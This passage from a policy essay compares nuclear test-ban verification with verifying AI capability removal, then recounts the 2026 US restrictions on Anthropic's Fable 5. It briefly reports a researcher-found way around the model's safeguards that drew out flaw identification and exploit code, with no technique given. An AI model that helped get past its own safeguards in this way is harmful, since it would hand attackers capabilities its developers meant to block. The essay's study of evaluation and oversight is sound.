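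Even with good methods, the two sides have to agree on how much checking is enough. Daley's main example is the negotiation of a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

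Suppose that 20 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 15% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. This calculation doesn't show whether either chance is high enough. Daley argues that each number of inspections reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

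Politicians can also exploit real technical doubts. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a test ban emphasized assumptions under which cheating would be easy, while supporters emphasized how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to conclude that "adequate" verification is a political settlement, which technical evidence can inform but not determine.

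His larger argument is that the demand for assurance and the fear of disclosure make each other worse. The process has four steps:

1. The inspected country fears that monitoring will reveal more than whether it is complying, so it restricts the data.
2. The restrictions leave the other country less certain.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

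Better technology does not necessarily resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy. A system that can detect a forbidden training run from records of chip use might also reveal a laboratory's schedule or where its computing is most vulnerable. The inspected country also has to consider what a future system could be used to learn from records that inspectors collect today.

Daley's test case is an agreement in which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain amount of computing. He does not discuss verifying that a capability has been removed, but the loop could be worse in that case. Satellites and electricity use provide some evidence about a data center without the owner's help, whereas nearly all the evidence about a private model requires access to it. An evaluator who found no sign of a capability might ask to retrain the model or examine its internal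 states, and granting either request would put more of the developer's secrets at risk.

In tests of an AI model, the number of inspections would correspond to the number of attempts at each task, the weeks allowed for testing and the budget for trying to restore the capability. Evaluators could estimate how much increasing each of these would improve the chance of finding any remaining capability, but they could not determine from those estimates how much remaining risk the public should bear.

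Daley suggests two ways to slow the loop. First, monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Second, experts from both sides should test possible ways to cheat, using assumptions agreed in advance, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as equally likely. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could help with the separation, although Daley points out that governments would still have to decide what risk to accept.

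The precedent for joint testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods for a test ban. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. Baker's history gives some reason to think the loop is not inevitable. Countries once regarded unannounced inspections as an unacceptable violation of sovereignty, but many accepted much wider access after the failure in Iraq.

### The Fable 5 restrictions

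A company and its own government can also disagree about what evidence is adequate, as they did over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone.

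Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern. According to Anthropic, the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private groups had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

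Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported method gave attackers little they could not already get, but it does not show what another method might get Fable 5 to do.

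Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but stopped more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access began returning the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear which changes had resolved the department's concerns, especially about foreign nationals. The public record therefore shows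 what evidence Anthropic offered, but not why the government lifted the restrictions.

None of that evidence concerned removal. Anthropic says that, because of its safeguards, Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities." This claim applies only to the product, because the underlying model still has abilities that trusted partners can use for defensive work through Mythos 5.

The two sides also disagreed about the standard. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with one narrow weakness, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. It does not think anyone can currently make a model's safeguards perfect. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun drafting a scale for the severity of such weaknesses. Severity would depend on how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone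 could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. If governments adopted the scale, the companies it applied to would have written the first draft of the kind of settlement Daley describes.

### Who would verify a removal today

The June order relied on export controls, which restrict who can access a technology. They gave the government a way to take Fable 5 off the market, but Anthropic did not have to prove that it had removed a capability before it could bring the model back.

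Anthropic has since promised the US government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Government evaluators would test the models' capabilities and safeguards with help from Anthropic's staff. The company has also offered computing power for government research and faster warnings about serious weaknesses. None of these commitments includes a standard for certifying that a dangerous ability has been removed.

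Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have access, and Krawec describes its measures as a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Evaluators need access to check a removal, but they would also need to know how hard to try to bring the capability back and what result would count as a failure.

At the end of June, Axios described the US approach as ad hoc. The previous week, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. If such a law covered claims that a capability had been removed, someone would have to set the minimum effort needed to recover it, just as the negotiators in 1963 had to choose a number of inspections.

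CAISI, AISI and private groups such as SecureBio have already tested leading models before release, so they could do much of the work. Whether they counted as independent would depend on who had to trust the result. CAISI belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5 and later approved its return. That may be acceptable for domestic regulation, but a rival government would have little reason to treat CAISI as neutral. An agreement between rivals would probably need joint inspections or an international body, and the developer would then have to let people from a country it regards as a threat examine its model.
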